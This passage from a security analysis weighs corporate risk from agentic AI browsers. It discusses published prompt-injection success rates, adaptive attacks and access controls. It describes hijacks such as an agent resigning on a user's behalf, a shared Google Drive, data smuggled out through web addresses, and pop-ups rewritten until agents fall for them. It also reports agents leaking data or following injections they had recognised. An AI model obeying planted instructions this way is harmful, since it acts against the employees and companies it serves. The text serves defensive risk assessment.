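Those numbers show that employees wanted the product, but not that a ban fails. One installation is a low threshold for a company with thousands of staff, and Cyberhaven collected the figures before Gartner advised blocking. Barr offered a prediction, and Security Boulevard cites no data on what employees did after a ban. It also recommends AI security products by name. Leland (2026), in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, makes the related point that security teams struggle to understand the AI tools already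 in their companies. That is plausible, but Leland is an executive at Island, which sells a managed browser.

Even if some employees do go around a ban, it doesn't follow that restricted use is safer. Call the number of people using unapproved agents under a ban *u*, and the number who would still use them if the company offered an approved one *v*. Let *s* be the number who would use the approved agent. If an unapproved user creates an average risk of *R* and an approved user a smaller risk of *r*, restricted use produces less total risk only when

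(*u* − *v*) × *R* > *s* × *r*

Suppose 50 people in a company of 1,000 would evade a ban on agentic browsers by using their own. If the company offered an approved agent, only 10 would still use their own, but 300 people would use the approved one. Restricted use would therefore replace 40 unapproved users with 300 approved ones, and it would reduce total risk only if an unapproved user were more than 7.5 times as risky as an approved user (300 divided by 40). If the company instead gave the approved agent only to the 40 people who would have evaded the ban, any reduction in risk per person would reduce total risk.

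These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the benefits of the extra 260 people using the browser. But the example shows that the argument from workarounds supports a small pilot for keen users much better than a general rollout. Those users may well be the AI-literate employees Xu would choose for a pilot anyway.

Agents have also spread to software that companies can't easily do without. When Gartner published its advice, Thurrott pointed out that Edge, which comes free with Windows, already met Gartner's definition of an AI browser, and that Chrome was on course to meet it too. Google launched auto browse in Chrome in January 2026, according to Exame's *Navegadores com IA* (2026). Леви's *Понять контекст и выполнить задачу* reports that a study by the Russian agency Smart Ranking found agent functions in about ten of the 14 browsers it examined. Of the 1,000 city residents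 surveyed, 74% had used AI built into a browser in the past month. However, they used it most often for translation and summaries, so the survey provides little evidence of demand for agents that act.

Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* concludes that blocking Comet or Atlas may be simple but restricting Chrome is much harder. The company was advertising its own alternative to Chrome, but reddogsecurity concedes the same point while arguing for a block.

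This objection, which Security Boulevard sums up as "You cannot ban Microsoft", is a good one against a ban on specific browsers. It is weaker against a ban on agentic browsing itself, because administrators can turn off the agent features in Edge and Chrome by policy without removing the browsers.

Security Boulevard also argues that the danger comes from AI agents in general, not from browsers, and points to the agents already inside Slack, Salesforce and Microsoft 365. Prompt injection does threaten all of these. But a browser agent can potentially use every site where the employee is signed in, while an agent inside one application may reach only that application's data. Blocking the browser agent would therefore remove some of the widest access, even though the other agents would still need to be dealt with. For that reason, the article's title is unfair in comparing the ban to rearranging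 deck chairs on the Titanic.

The critics are more convincing when they say that risk differs by task. Gartner's own pilot conditions allow low-risk tasks and exclude sensitive data. But it is hard to decide which tasks are low-risk. Francis Fabrizi, a security analyst at Keirstone, gave ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business* the examples of summarising long meetings and booking travel within company policy. Neither sounds dangerous, but OpenAI's test agent resigned on a user's behalf when asked only to draft an out-of-office reply. A company therefore has to judge a task by which accounts the agent can access and what it can do with them, rather than by how modest the request sounds.

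Waiting also has a downside. Rob T Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told ITPro that "the productivity gains are real", though he questioned whether companies' security could cope with an agent that has so much access. Gartner (2026) reported in November that AI-driven competitive displacement had entered the top five emerging risks in its quarterly survey. But the survey wasn't about browsers, and AI strategy miscalculation entered the top five at the same time, so it supports caution as much as haste. In December 2025, Thurrott thought that no AI browser automated tasks well. Today's products are more capable, but a company considering one would do better to time its own staff on the task than to rely on general claims about productivity.

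### Disagreements about facts and about tolerance

The two kinds of disagreement are easier to tell apart if we imagine that both sides accept the same numbers. Suppose an agent books 200 business trips a year, saves 15 minutes on each, and makes one mistake that costs £300. The company gains 50 hours of staff time for £300, and most managers would accept that. Now suppose the yearly mistake is sending one patient's medical record to a stranger. A hospital may refuse however many hours the agent saves, while a firm that holds no medical records never faces the choice. The hospital can agree with everyone else about the technology and still have a lower tolerance for this kind of harm. Critics therefore can't use better evidence about browsers to refute Gartner's advice that organisations with low tolerance should block for longer.

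Other parts of the dispute are factual. A company could find out how many employees go around a ban by checking its devices and network logs before and after the ban starts. Testing can help show how much risk an agent adds to an employee's work and how often attacks succeed against an agent under tight restrictions. Vendors' surveys and predictions don't settle these questions, and neither does Gartner's advisory.

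Companies still have to decide how to act before the answers arrive. NIST's 2011 guide to managing information security risk defines risk tolerance to include how much uncertainty an organisation will accept. By that definition, Gartner and Malik differ in risk tolerance even where they agree on the facts, because Gartner wants the uncertainty reduced before use and Malik is willing to reduce it through limited use. Gartner's position is more persuasive for work in signed-in accounts with sensitive data, because a company can't undo a leak. For research on public websites in a signed-out browser, mistakes are usually easy to correct, and the company would learn more from a small trial than from another year of waiting.

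## Likelihood: what attack success rates show

The likelihood of a hijack depends on how often an agent reads a page carrying an injection and how often the injection works. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 pages a year and 1% of the injections they read work. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection, the company should expect about one successful attack every ten years. If one page in 100 carries one, it should expect about ten a year.

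AI developers publish a lot about how often attacks succeed, because they can measure that in a test environment. There is much less evidence about how often agents encounter attacks.

### How often agents meet attacks

Researchers at Perplexity and two American universities collected injections (instructions meant to divert an agent from its task) from live websites for *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A classifier (a model that sorts pages into suspicious and harmless) had flagged about 603,000 of the pages that a working browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched simple text patterns, bringing the total to about 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models vote twice on whether each page contained an injection. In all, 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes,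 or about 150 a day.

People plant injections on the live web, and agents encounter them. But the paper doesn't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the rate can't be calculated from the 58,036 figure. That figure would be worrying if the agent had read ten million pages, but trivial if it had read ten billion.

The count may also be too low or too high. It leaves out any injection that both the classifier and the text patterns missed, and it includes attempts that may do little harm. Fake verification requests and fake policy updates were common, but so were "preference overrides", which presumably push the agent towards some product or answer.

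Many of the attacks look careless. In about a quarter of the finished collection, the injection shares no language with the page around it, and is usually English text on a page in another language. This suggests that people are pasting the same text widely rather than targeting one company. The injections are also fairly weak. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from the collection unchanged against seven agents, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks.

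In a targeted attack, the attacker largely controls whether the agent encounters the injection. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email, and an agent that summarises the inbox will read it. A low rate of injections on the web therefore shouldn't much reassure a company whose agents read incoming mail.

### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Some testers count individual attempts, while others count scenarios and treat a scenario as broken if any attempt on it works. A scenario is a task combined with a place to plant the attack.

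An attack success rate can change a lot depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the attacker succeeded in 7% of scenarios.

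Attack success rates also depend on how a test defines success. *BrowseSafe++* reports two tests of Claude Sonnet 5. In the first, another AI model judged that Sonnet 5 had followed the injection on at least 19.74% of pages. In the second, a checker looked at whether the attacker had achieved a fixed goal, and unchanged injections did so on only 2.05% of tasks. If an agent followed part of an injection and then stopped, the attack would presumably count as successful in the first test but not in the second.

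### Anthropic's browser figures

When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in 2025, it reported that attacks worked 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Later that year it tested the extension against a tougher attacker, a program that tried and combined many techniques known to work and had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported that the original safeguards cut this attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 only from 13.8% to 10.7%, a reduction of less than a quarter, compared with more than half in the earlier test.

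In the same test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. These are percentages of attempts, and Anthropic didn't say how many environments had at least one successful attack. With 25 environments and 100 attempts at each, a rate of 1.4% would mean 35 successes, which could all have come from one environment or been spread across all 25. The difference matters to a business because a weakness in one unusual task is easy to avoid.

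By July 2026 Anthropic had replaced this test with one that has 129 scenarios, each containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, so the results cover only what happens after an encounter. It ran each model in Claude Cowork, its agent product for office work, first with no safeguards and then in auto mode. Auto mode has a set of detectors that look for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads, and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting:

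| Model | No safeguards, attempts | No safeguards, scenarios | Auto mode, attempts | Auto mode, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 4.5's 8.0% and Opus 4.8's 31.5% don't show that Anthropic's models got worse, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed between the two tests. The July test allows a fair comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Opus 5 by itself resists attacks far better.

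Without safeguards, attackers broke Mythos 5 in more than half the scenarios, but in auto mode their success rate was also zero. So most of the protection in this test seems to come from auto mode rather than the model. Customers can use Cowork without auto mode, though the detectors always run. Anthropic gives no browser result for that setting, but the risk is probably between the rates without safeguards and those in auto mode.

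### What zero out of 129 means

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker with ten attempts breaks a scenario of this kind. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no breaks in 129 is (1 − *p*)^129. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

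If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20. Anthropic would need to test roughly 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack to lower the limit from 2.3% to 0.1%.

Ten attempts on one scenario are weaker evidence than one attempt on each of ten scenarios, because a browser that resists an attack once is likely to resist it again in the same scenario. Counting the 1,290 attempts instead of the scenarios would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but it would make the browser look safer than the evidence supports.

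Even the 2.3% limit holds only if the scenarios resemble the attacks that a company will face. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and a statistical limit can't account for techniques that its testers didn't think of. But Anthropic says it gave the attackers an advantage by letting them work directly on the test scenarios. A criminal usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attack.

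### Why repeated attempts don't simply add up

Estimates of the danger from repeated attacks are often wrong because they assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs competitions to attack AI agents, shows why this assumption fails. Gray Swan built it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other software tools. Anthropic used 1,130 of its attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models.

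A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

This is probably because some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose that every attack fails in 980 of 1,000 scenarios, and one attempt in ten succeeds in the other 20. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%, but even with unlimited attempts, an attacker could succeed in at most 2% of the scenarios.

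Opus 5's browser results without safeguards fit this pattern. About 48 of the 1,290 attack attempts succeeded, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, about four in ten attempts succeeded. If the successes had been spread randomly across all the scenarios, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one.

Older models show the same effect over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.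 The 78.6% and 57.1% figures would match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so a single scenario may change the result by seven percentage points.

A company's risk doesn't climb towards certainty just because its agents read thousands of pages, as long as its tasks resemble the scenarios in which agents resist attacks. But if one of its routine tasks resembles a scenario in which attacks often succeed, its risk is far above the average. The company can't tell from a published average which case applies to it, so it needs to test its own tasks.

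### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injection in internal tests, up from 96.23% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates imply that attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, measured per query to the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages aren't the probability of a breach in a working product.

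The attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI attacker like the one that OpenAI had used against Atlas. In OpenAI's test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. But OpenAI also uses this kind of attacker to train its models, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than it resists attacks in general. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. If that is still true, a human with a new idea may succeed against Astra more than 0.21% of the time.

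In Gray Swan's benchmark, an outside check that used 1,810 attacks and up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's rate isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks and Astra had safeguards on, while Opus 5 did not. Sol was tested on both sets, with rates of 27.0% on OpenAI's and 20.0% on Anthropic's, so it provides a rough basis for comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was just under a third, which suggests but doesn't prove that Opus 5 is harder to hijack.

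Rankings can reverse between tests. In OpenAI's internal tests, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), did slightly better than Sol. On the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic ran, they did much worse, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, compared with 20.0% for Sol. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could pick the wrong model.

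None of these OpenAI results is specifically about browsing. In the closest test, the agent had a browsing task and could reach a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't the rate to expect in everyday use.

OpenAI also measured harm that occurs without planted instructions. It gave its models office tasks with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, and told them when to ask for approval. Astra still caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Sol. Astra's rate for data leaks alone was 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so these aren't everyday rates either.

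Some buyers have even less evidence. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how a defence responds. Testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as researchers showed in an October 2025 paper that the NCSC has cited. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and human ingenuity to get past 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules).

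*BrowseSafe++* applies the same idea to browser agents. The researchers ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks in a sealed test environment, with an injection planted in each task. If an injection failed, one AI model diagnosed the failure from a record of the agent's actions, and another rewrote the injection. This continued for up to 64 attempts. The attack success rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, from 0.49% to 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and to between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models.

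The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.5 more often than 64 independent attempts would have. At 0.49% each, those would produce at least one success about 27% of the time, so the attacker must have learned something from its failures. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attacks were fixed, repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if they were independent.

These results are alarming, but the attacker could watch the agent fail and try again on exactly the same page, which a criminal can do only with a similar agent of their own. Many of the attacks also aimed only to change the agent's answer, which an employee may still catch. When the goal was to change something in an application, such as a file or a message, the success rate fell to 7.90% against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5.

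In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a more deceptive kind of attack. They put pop-ups on copies of ten real websites, including shops, travel sites and a news site. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a message that the user's session had expired, and a screenshot didn't show where its button led. The attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake sign-in form, granted a permission or downloaded a file. An AI model could revise each pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

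On average, the revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, both against agents that received only screenshots and against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both agents ran on a small open model, and the original pop-ups had already succeeded against it 89% to 92% of the time when it had no defence, so adapting the attacks could do little to raise the success rate further.

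The results for individual defences are more useful. SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for signs of injection, initially limited the attack success rate to 15.9% against one of the agents, but the rate rose to 80.6% after the attacker adapted. Several defences also stopped nearly all the pop-ups from an older benchmark, which openly stated the malicious task, but detected very few of the disguised ones.

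The study didn't include Claude, GPT or any vendor's own safeguards, so it doesn't show how well auto mode would work, but it does suggest a possible weakness. Auto mode's detectors look for text that resembles a planted instruction, so they may miss a notice about an expired session, which looks like a normal part of the web. Auto mode would then depend on its other layer, the classifier that checks actions, to stop the agent from typing a password into the wrong site.

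### False alarms

A detector that catches every attack is useless if it also flags every harmless page. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own pop-ups, the success rate of attacks on the agent that received the list of page elements fell from 87.0% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. Another defence, which compares each action with the user's task, interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs.

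The strongest general models also show this trade-off. Chen and colleagues asked them to classify thousands of pages, half with an injection and half with it removed. When the models read the pages' HTML code, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.32% of the clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.03%. The paper's figures imply that Astra caught about 96% of the attacks and Opus 5.5 about 80%. The researchers' own small detector did better than both, wrongly flagging 1.35% of clean pages and catching about 98% of attacks, but they had trained it on pages from the same collection.

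False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection, a detector with Astra's error rate would flag about 1,430 harmless pages for each real attack. One with Opus 5.5's rate would flag about 400, and one with the small detector's rate about 135. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms than these test pages, most of which had previously carried an injection. Still, employees who see hundreds of false warnings for each real one will probably stop reading the warnings.

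A model may also follow an attack that it can recognise. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when the researchers asked. A detector therefore helps only if something else stops the agent when the detector raises an alarm.

### Has Opus 5 solved the problem?

The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the result of zero in 129, but the article explains that the zero holds only in auto mode. Boris Cherny of Anthropic more modestly called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

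Cherny's claim has good support. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model that Anthropic tested against the Gray Swan attacks, and that test used no extra safeguards. Auto mode's design also makes sense, because an attacker has to get a planted passage past the detectors and then a harmful action past the classifier.

The headline is overstated, partly because it attributes to the model a result that auto mode also produced for Mythos 5. The browser test also allowed only ten attempts per scenario. In the coding test, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with the detectors on. That test didn't include the classifier that blocks actions, so it doesn't predict how auto mode would perform, but it shows that the detectors let some attacks through when the attacker is persistent.

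It is also unclear how much the testers could revise their attacks after seeing auto mode respond. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but describes the browser scenarios as a curated set that already contains the attacks. Its results also don't include how often auto mode blocks harmless work, and a defence can easily reach a zero attack success rate by blocking too much, as the retrained pop-up detector shows.

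Zenity took over Claude in Chrome a few weeks after Opus 5 came out. Claude was in its ask-before-acting mode, so the takeover doesn't directly contradict the auto mode result. But it is a reminder that one vendor's agent can have very different levels of protection depending on a setting.

A more convincing test would let outside attackers make hundreds of attempts against auto mode, include disguised notices such as fake sign-in requests, and report false alarms as well as successes. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack its latest models, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published these figures. Until such results exist, a company using auto mode can reasonably treat a successful hijack as unlikely on any one task, but it should still plan for the possibility.

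## Limits on access: which accounts, sites and actions the agent may use

A company that can't rule out a hijack can still decide what a hijacked agent is able to reach. Better models and detectors lower the chance of a hijack, while limits on access mainly lower the harm that follows. Both affect the loss a company should expect in a year:

expected loss = tasks × chance of a hijack per task × average harm per hijack

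Suppose a company's agents carry out 20,000 tasks a year and attackers hijack one in 10,000, or two a year. If the agent can read customer files and send email, and each hijack costs £50,000, the expected loss is £100,000 a year. If the agent can reach only suppliers' price lists, and each hijack costs £500, the expected loss is £1,000. A model that was 100 times harder to hijack would save just as much, but the company would have to rely on the developer's claim about the model, whereas it can check for itself which accounts the agent is signed in to.

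David C estimates the possible harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Borah similarly advises assuming that someone will hijack the agent, working out the worst it could do, and removing everything it doesn't need. Security engineers call this least privilege, which here means giving the agent only the accounts, sites and actions its task needs. The method doesn't require a reliable attack success rate, which is useful because published rates vary so much.

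Some access limits also lower the chance of a hijack, because an agent that can open only five sites won't read an injection planted on any other site.

### Configuration and access control

A company needs both configuration and access control because they address different risks. Turning off data retention, for example, reduces the company data that a breach of the provider could expose, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger.

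A product's data retention options can also rule it out before a company draws up a site list. Claude in Chrome doesn't support zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, so companies that require it can't use the product.

Defaults also need rechecking because vendors can change them. In late August 2026, Anthropic had the extension off by default on Enterprise plans. By November, it was on by default unless the customer had already disabled it. It stayed off until an owner turned it on only for organisations that had enabled the settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. An administrator who read the August documentation and did nothing could have ended up with the extension on without anyone having approved it.

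Logged-out mode is a setting that keeps the agent out of all the user's accounts. In December 2025 OpenAI recommended it to Atlas users for any task that didn't need a signed-in site, and suggested signing in only to the sites required for other tasks. A hijacked agent in logged-out mode can still leak whatever the employee typed into the request, submit public forms and return a false answer.

Saved passwords can undo this protection. Google says Gemini in Chrome can sign in to sites with Google Password Manager if the user permits it. Anthropic offers an integration with the password manager 1Password, off by default for organisations, that fills in the password without showing it to Claude. But once the agent is signed in, a hijacker can still use the account.

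A business can also limit access on the website instead of in the browser. If the agent signs in to the customer database with a read-only account, the database's server rejects every edit from that account. Even a flaw like ShadowPrompt, which let a malicious page pass instructions to Claude as though the user had typed them, would not let the attacker edit records through that account. This limit doesn't depend on any browser feature, so it still applies if the business switches to another browser.

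### What a company can enforce in late 2026

According to Microsoft, the agent feature in Edge for Business, now called browsing with Copilot, works on no site until an administrator sets an allowlist of permitted sites, even if the feature is turned on. Administrators can also set a blocklist, which overrides the allowlist. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* describes how a company can instead allow every site and block a few, but then the agent can use any site the administrator forgot to block.

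Administrators can also switch on a ready-made list of common work sites, as Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* explains. They should read the list first, because outsiders can write on many such sites. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommended starting with a short list.

Google's three policies for auto browse are a general setting, a list of allowed addresses and a list of blocked addresses. In April, Google announced the feature for eligible Workspace users in the United States in *New ways to navigate the AI era* (Still and Berschadski, 2026), but in May its administrator help still listed the feature as unavailable to managed users. American customers should therefore confirm that the policies work on their own machines.

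In Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, ordinary software checks a page's address before the agent may act on the page (*site_policy*, 2025). The software refuses addresses that don't use an encrypted connection, and it refuses by default if no list determines whether an address is allowed. The model's output can't change these decisions. The 2025 version used Google's lists, not the customer's, but by June 2026 Chromium also contained a file for checking addresses against company policy, so customers' lists probably work the same way. The 2025 code made an exception for services running on the user's own computer, which Zenity's researchers used to attack Gemini in Chrome in 2026.

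Google also applies the employee's access rules to the agent. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that if an employee isn't allowed to export certain data, the agent isn't either. As with Microsoft's similar rule, the agent still has far more authority than most tasks need.

Anthropic lets owners on Team and Enterprise plans set a site allowlist and blocklist, which cover both the Chrome extension and the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads for them, but Claude's tools stop working on it. On Enterprise plans with custom roles, administrators can also decide which roles get the extension. A separate Chrome policy limits which organisation's accounts can use the extension. Without that policy, an employee might sign in with a personal Claude account that isn't subject to the company's lists.

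Anthropic also forbids certain actions on every site. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions, among others, but doesn't specify what enforces the ban. Borah calls Claude's safeguards "soft boundaries", which the model follows but could cross. He offers no test of this, though two details in the guide suggest he is at least partly right. One of the forbidden actions is completing instructions found in emails or web content. No ordinary program can reliably recognise that; if one could, prompt injection would already be solved. The guide also warns that if an employee chooses to skip all approvals, "nothing checks its actions automatically", so only the model seems left to refuse a purchase.

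Claude is supposed to get explicit approval before changing permission settings, yet Zenity reported that its attack shared a victim's entire Google Drive. Anthropic may have strengthened the rule since. Until Anthropic documents how the software blocks these actions, a company should treat the list as a probabilistic control, which lowers the chance of harm but can fail on any attempt.

Morales writes in *Comet policies and controls* that companies can use device management to set more than 500 of Chromium's browser policies in Perplexity's Comet, including lists of blocked sites. These site rules apply to the whole browser, so blocking webmail for the agent would also block it for the employee. A company could avoid this by giving employees Comet for agent tasks and another browser for everything else.

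OpenAI's strongest limit on access is the separate browser built into its desktop app. A company that wants to keep the agent away from signed-in accounts should use that browser instead of the Chrome extension and forbid employees from importing their logins.

| Limit | What enforces it | Can the employee override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge: site lists for the agent | Browser software | No |
| Chrome: site lists for auto browse | Browser software, judging by Chromium's code | Probably not, if the administrator enforces the policy |
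| Claude: site lists | Software that disables Claude's tools, at least in the built-in browser | No, within the company's account |
| Claude: forbidden actions | Probably the model, at least in part | No, but a planted instruction might |
| OpenAI's built-in browser: no Chrome logins | Separate cookie storage | Yes, by signing in by hand |
| Comet: blocked sites | Browser software | No, but the employee loses the site as well |
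| Any product: read-only account | The website's server | Only by signing the agent in to another account |

Site lists can also miss routes that don't go through a web page. When Claude's side panel runs as a Cowork session, it supports connectors, which link Claude directly to services such as email. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the Gemini Spark agent uses connected apps as well as websites. A company that keeps webmail off the list but leaves a mail connector on may still give the agent access to email.

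### When an allowed site carries strangers' text

An allowlist controls which sites the agent visits, but not who wrote the content it reads there. This matters little for a company's own policy manual but a great deal for webmail, where anyone with the address can add text. Support tickets, shared documents, calendar invitations and the notes that a customer database copies from a public contact form are just as open.

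Webmail is the hardest case because an attacker can use it both to send instructions to the agent and to make the agent send harmful messages. In OpenAI's resignation attack, the agent read the planted email and sent the resignation through the same mail service, so an allowlist containing only that service would have permitted every step. A ticket system can have the same weakness, because a reply to a ticket goes to whoever opened it.

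Finer rules in the browser don't help much. Edge ignores everything in an address after the site's name, so an administrator can't allow the inbox but block the page for writing messages. Because Edge also matches subdomains automatically, approving a company's main site also approves any forgotten test site under the same name. ShadowPrompt exploited the same kind of trust in subdomains.

A list of allowed sites, even reputable ones, would not stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's account on one of those sites. If the agent may use an online document service, for example, an attacker could plant an instruction for it to copy customer details into a document that the attacker owns on the same service.

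The company can deal with this outside the browser by keeping the agent off the site or giving it an account that can read tickets but not answer them. It could also set up a mailbox that accepts only internal messages, although a criminal who takes over a colleague's account could still write to it. Rules that track data between sites may close some of the remaining gaps. The company shouldn't treat a site as trusted just because it pays for it.

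### Privileges that drop to the author's level

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. So a model that reads email from outsiders shouldn't have any tool that the company wouldn't give those outsiders.

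In set notation, if *P*(*x*) is the set of things that *x* may do, an agent working for an employee and reading text by authors 1 to *n* may do only

*P*(employee) ∩ *P*(author 1) ∩ … ∩ *P*(author *n*)

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain". If one author is an attacker, the agent can do only what the attacker could already do, so the attacker should gain nothing by hijacking it. This rule would have stopped the agent that resigned on a user's behalf, because a stranger has no right to send email from the user's account.

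The rule still allows the agent to take some actions. If a customer writes in with a new telephone number, the agent could update that customer's number, because customers are entitled to change their own, but it could not change anyone else's while handling the message.

The rule has to cover what the agent has already read as well as what it can do. Suppose the agent reads a confidential contract and then opens a stranger's email. A rule that covered only actions would still let the agent post on an open forum or submit a company's public contact form, because anyone may do so. An instruction in the email could then make the agent post the contract on the forum, revealing it to the attacker. One way to prevent this is to start a new session, without the earlier material, before the agent opens outside text.

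Applying the rule in a browser is also difficult. The session cookie gives the agent the employee's full authority, and vendors' lists of permitted sites don't shrink after the agent reads a stranger's message. It is often unclear who wrote what, since one page may combine a company's text with comments and advertisements from dozens of others. A company can only approximate the rule, by deciding beforehand which outsiders a task involves and giving the agent an account with roughly those outsiders' rights.

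### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison proposed a simpler test in June 2025. He warned against letting one agent access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack.

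Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, extends the idea from stolen data to other kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

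"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record, a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent, or some other reliable check on what it does. The extension matters for business because a planted instruction could make an agent corrupt the company's accounts even if the agent can't send anything out and so doesn't complete Willison's trifecta.

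An agentic browser in an employee's signed-in profile has all three properties from the start. A research agent in a logged-out browser lacks access to private data but can still read strangers' pages and fill in public forms. Meta's original diagram labelled this combination safe, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk" after Willison objected. He was right, because a hijacked research agent could still send abusive messages through public forms or make false reservations.

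Even an agent that can only open pages can send data out, because a web address can contain text. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent open a page on the attacker's site with a customer's name in the address. A company that wants an agent to read private data and strangers' text without sending data out therefore has to restrict which sites the agent can open, as well as turn off form filling.

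The remaining option is to keep untrusted text away from an agent that edits sensitive records. This can work for moving figures between two internal systems if outsiders can't write in either, but it fails once someone adds a customer comments field to one of them. A session may also contain untrusted text from earlier use. Cowork saves side panel sessions to the employee's history, so resuming an old one may bring a stranger's text into a task that was supposed to be free of it.

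### An agent that updates customer records

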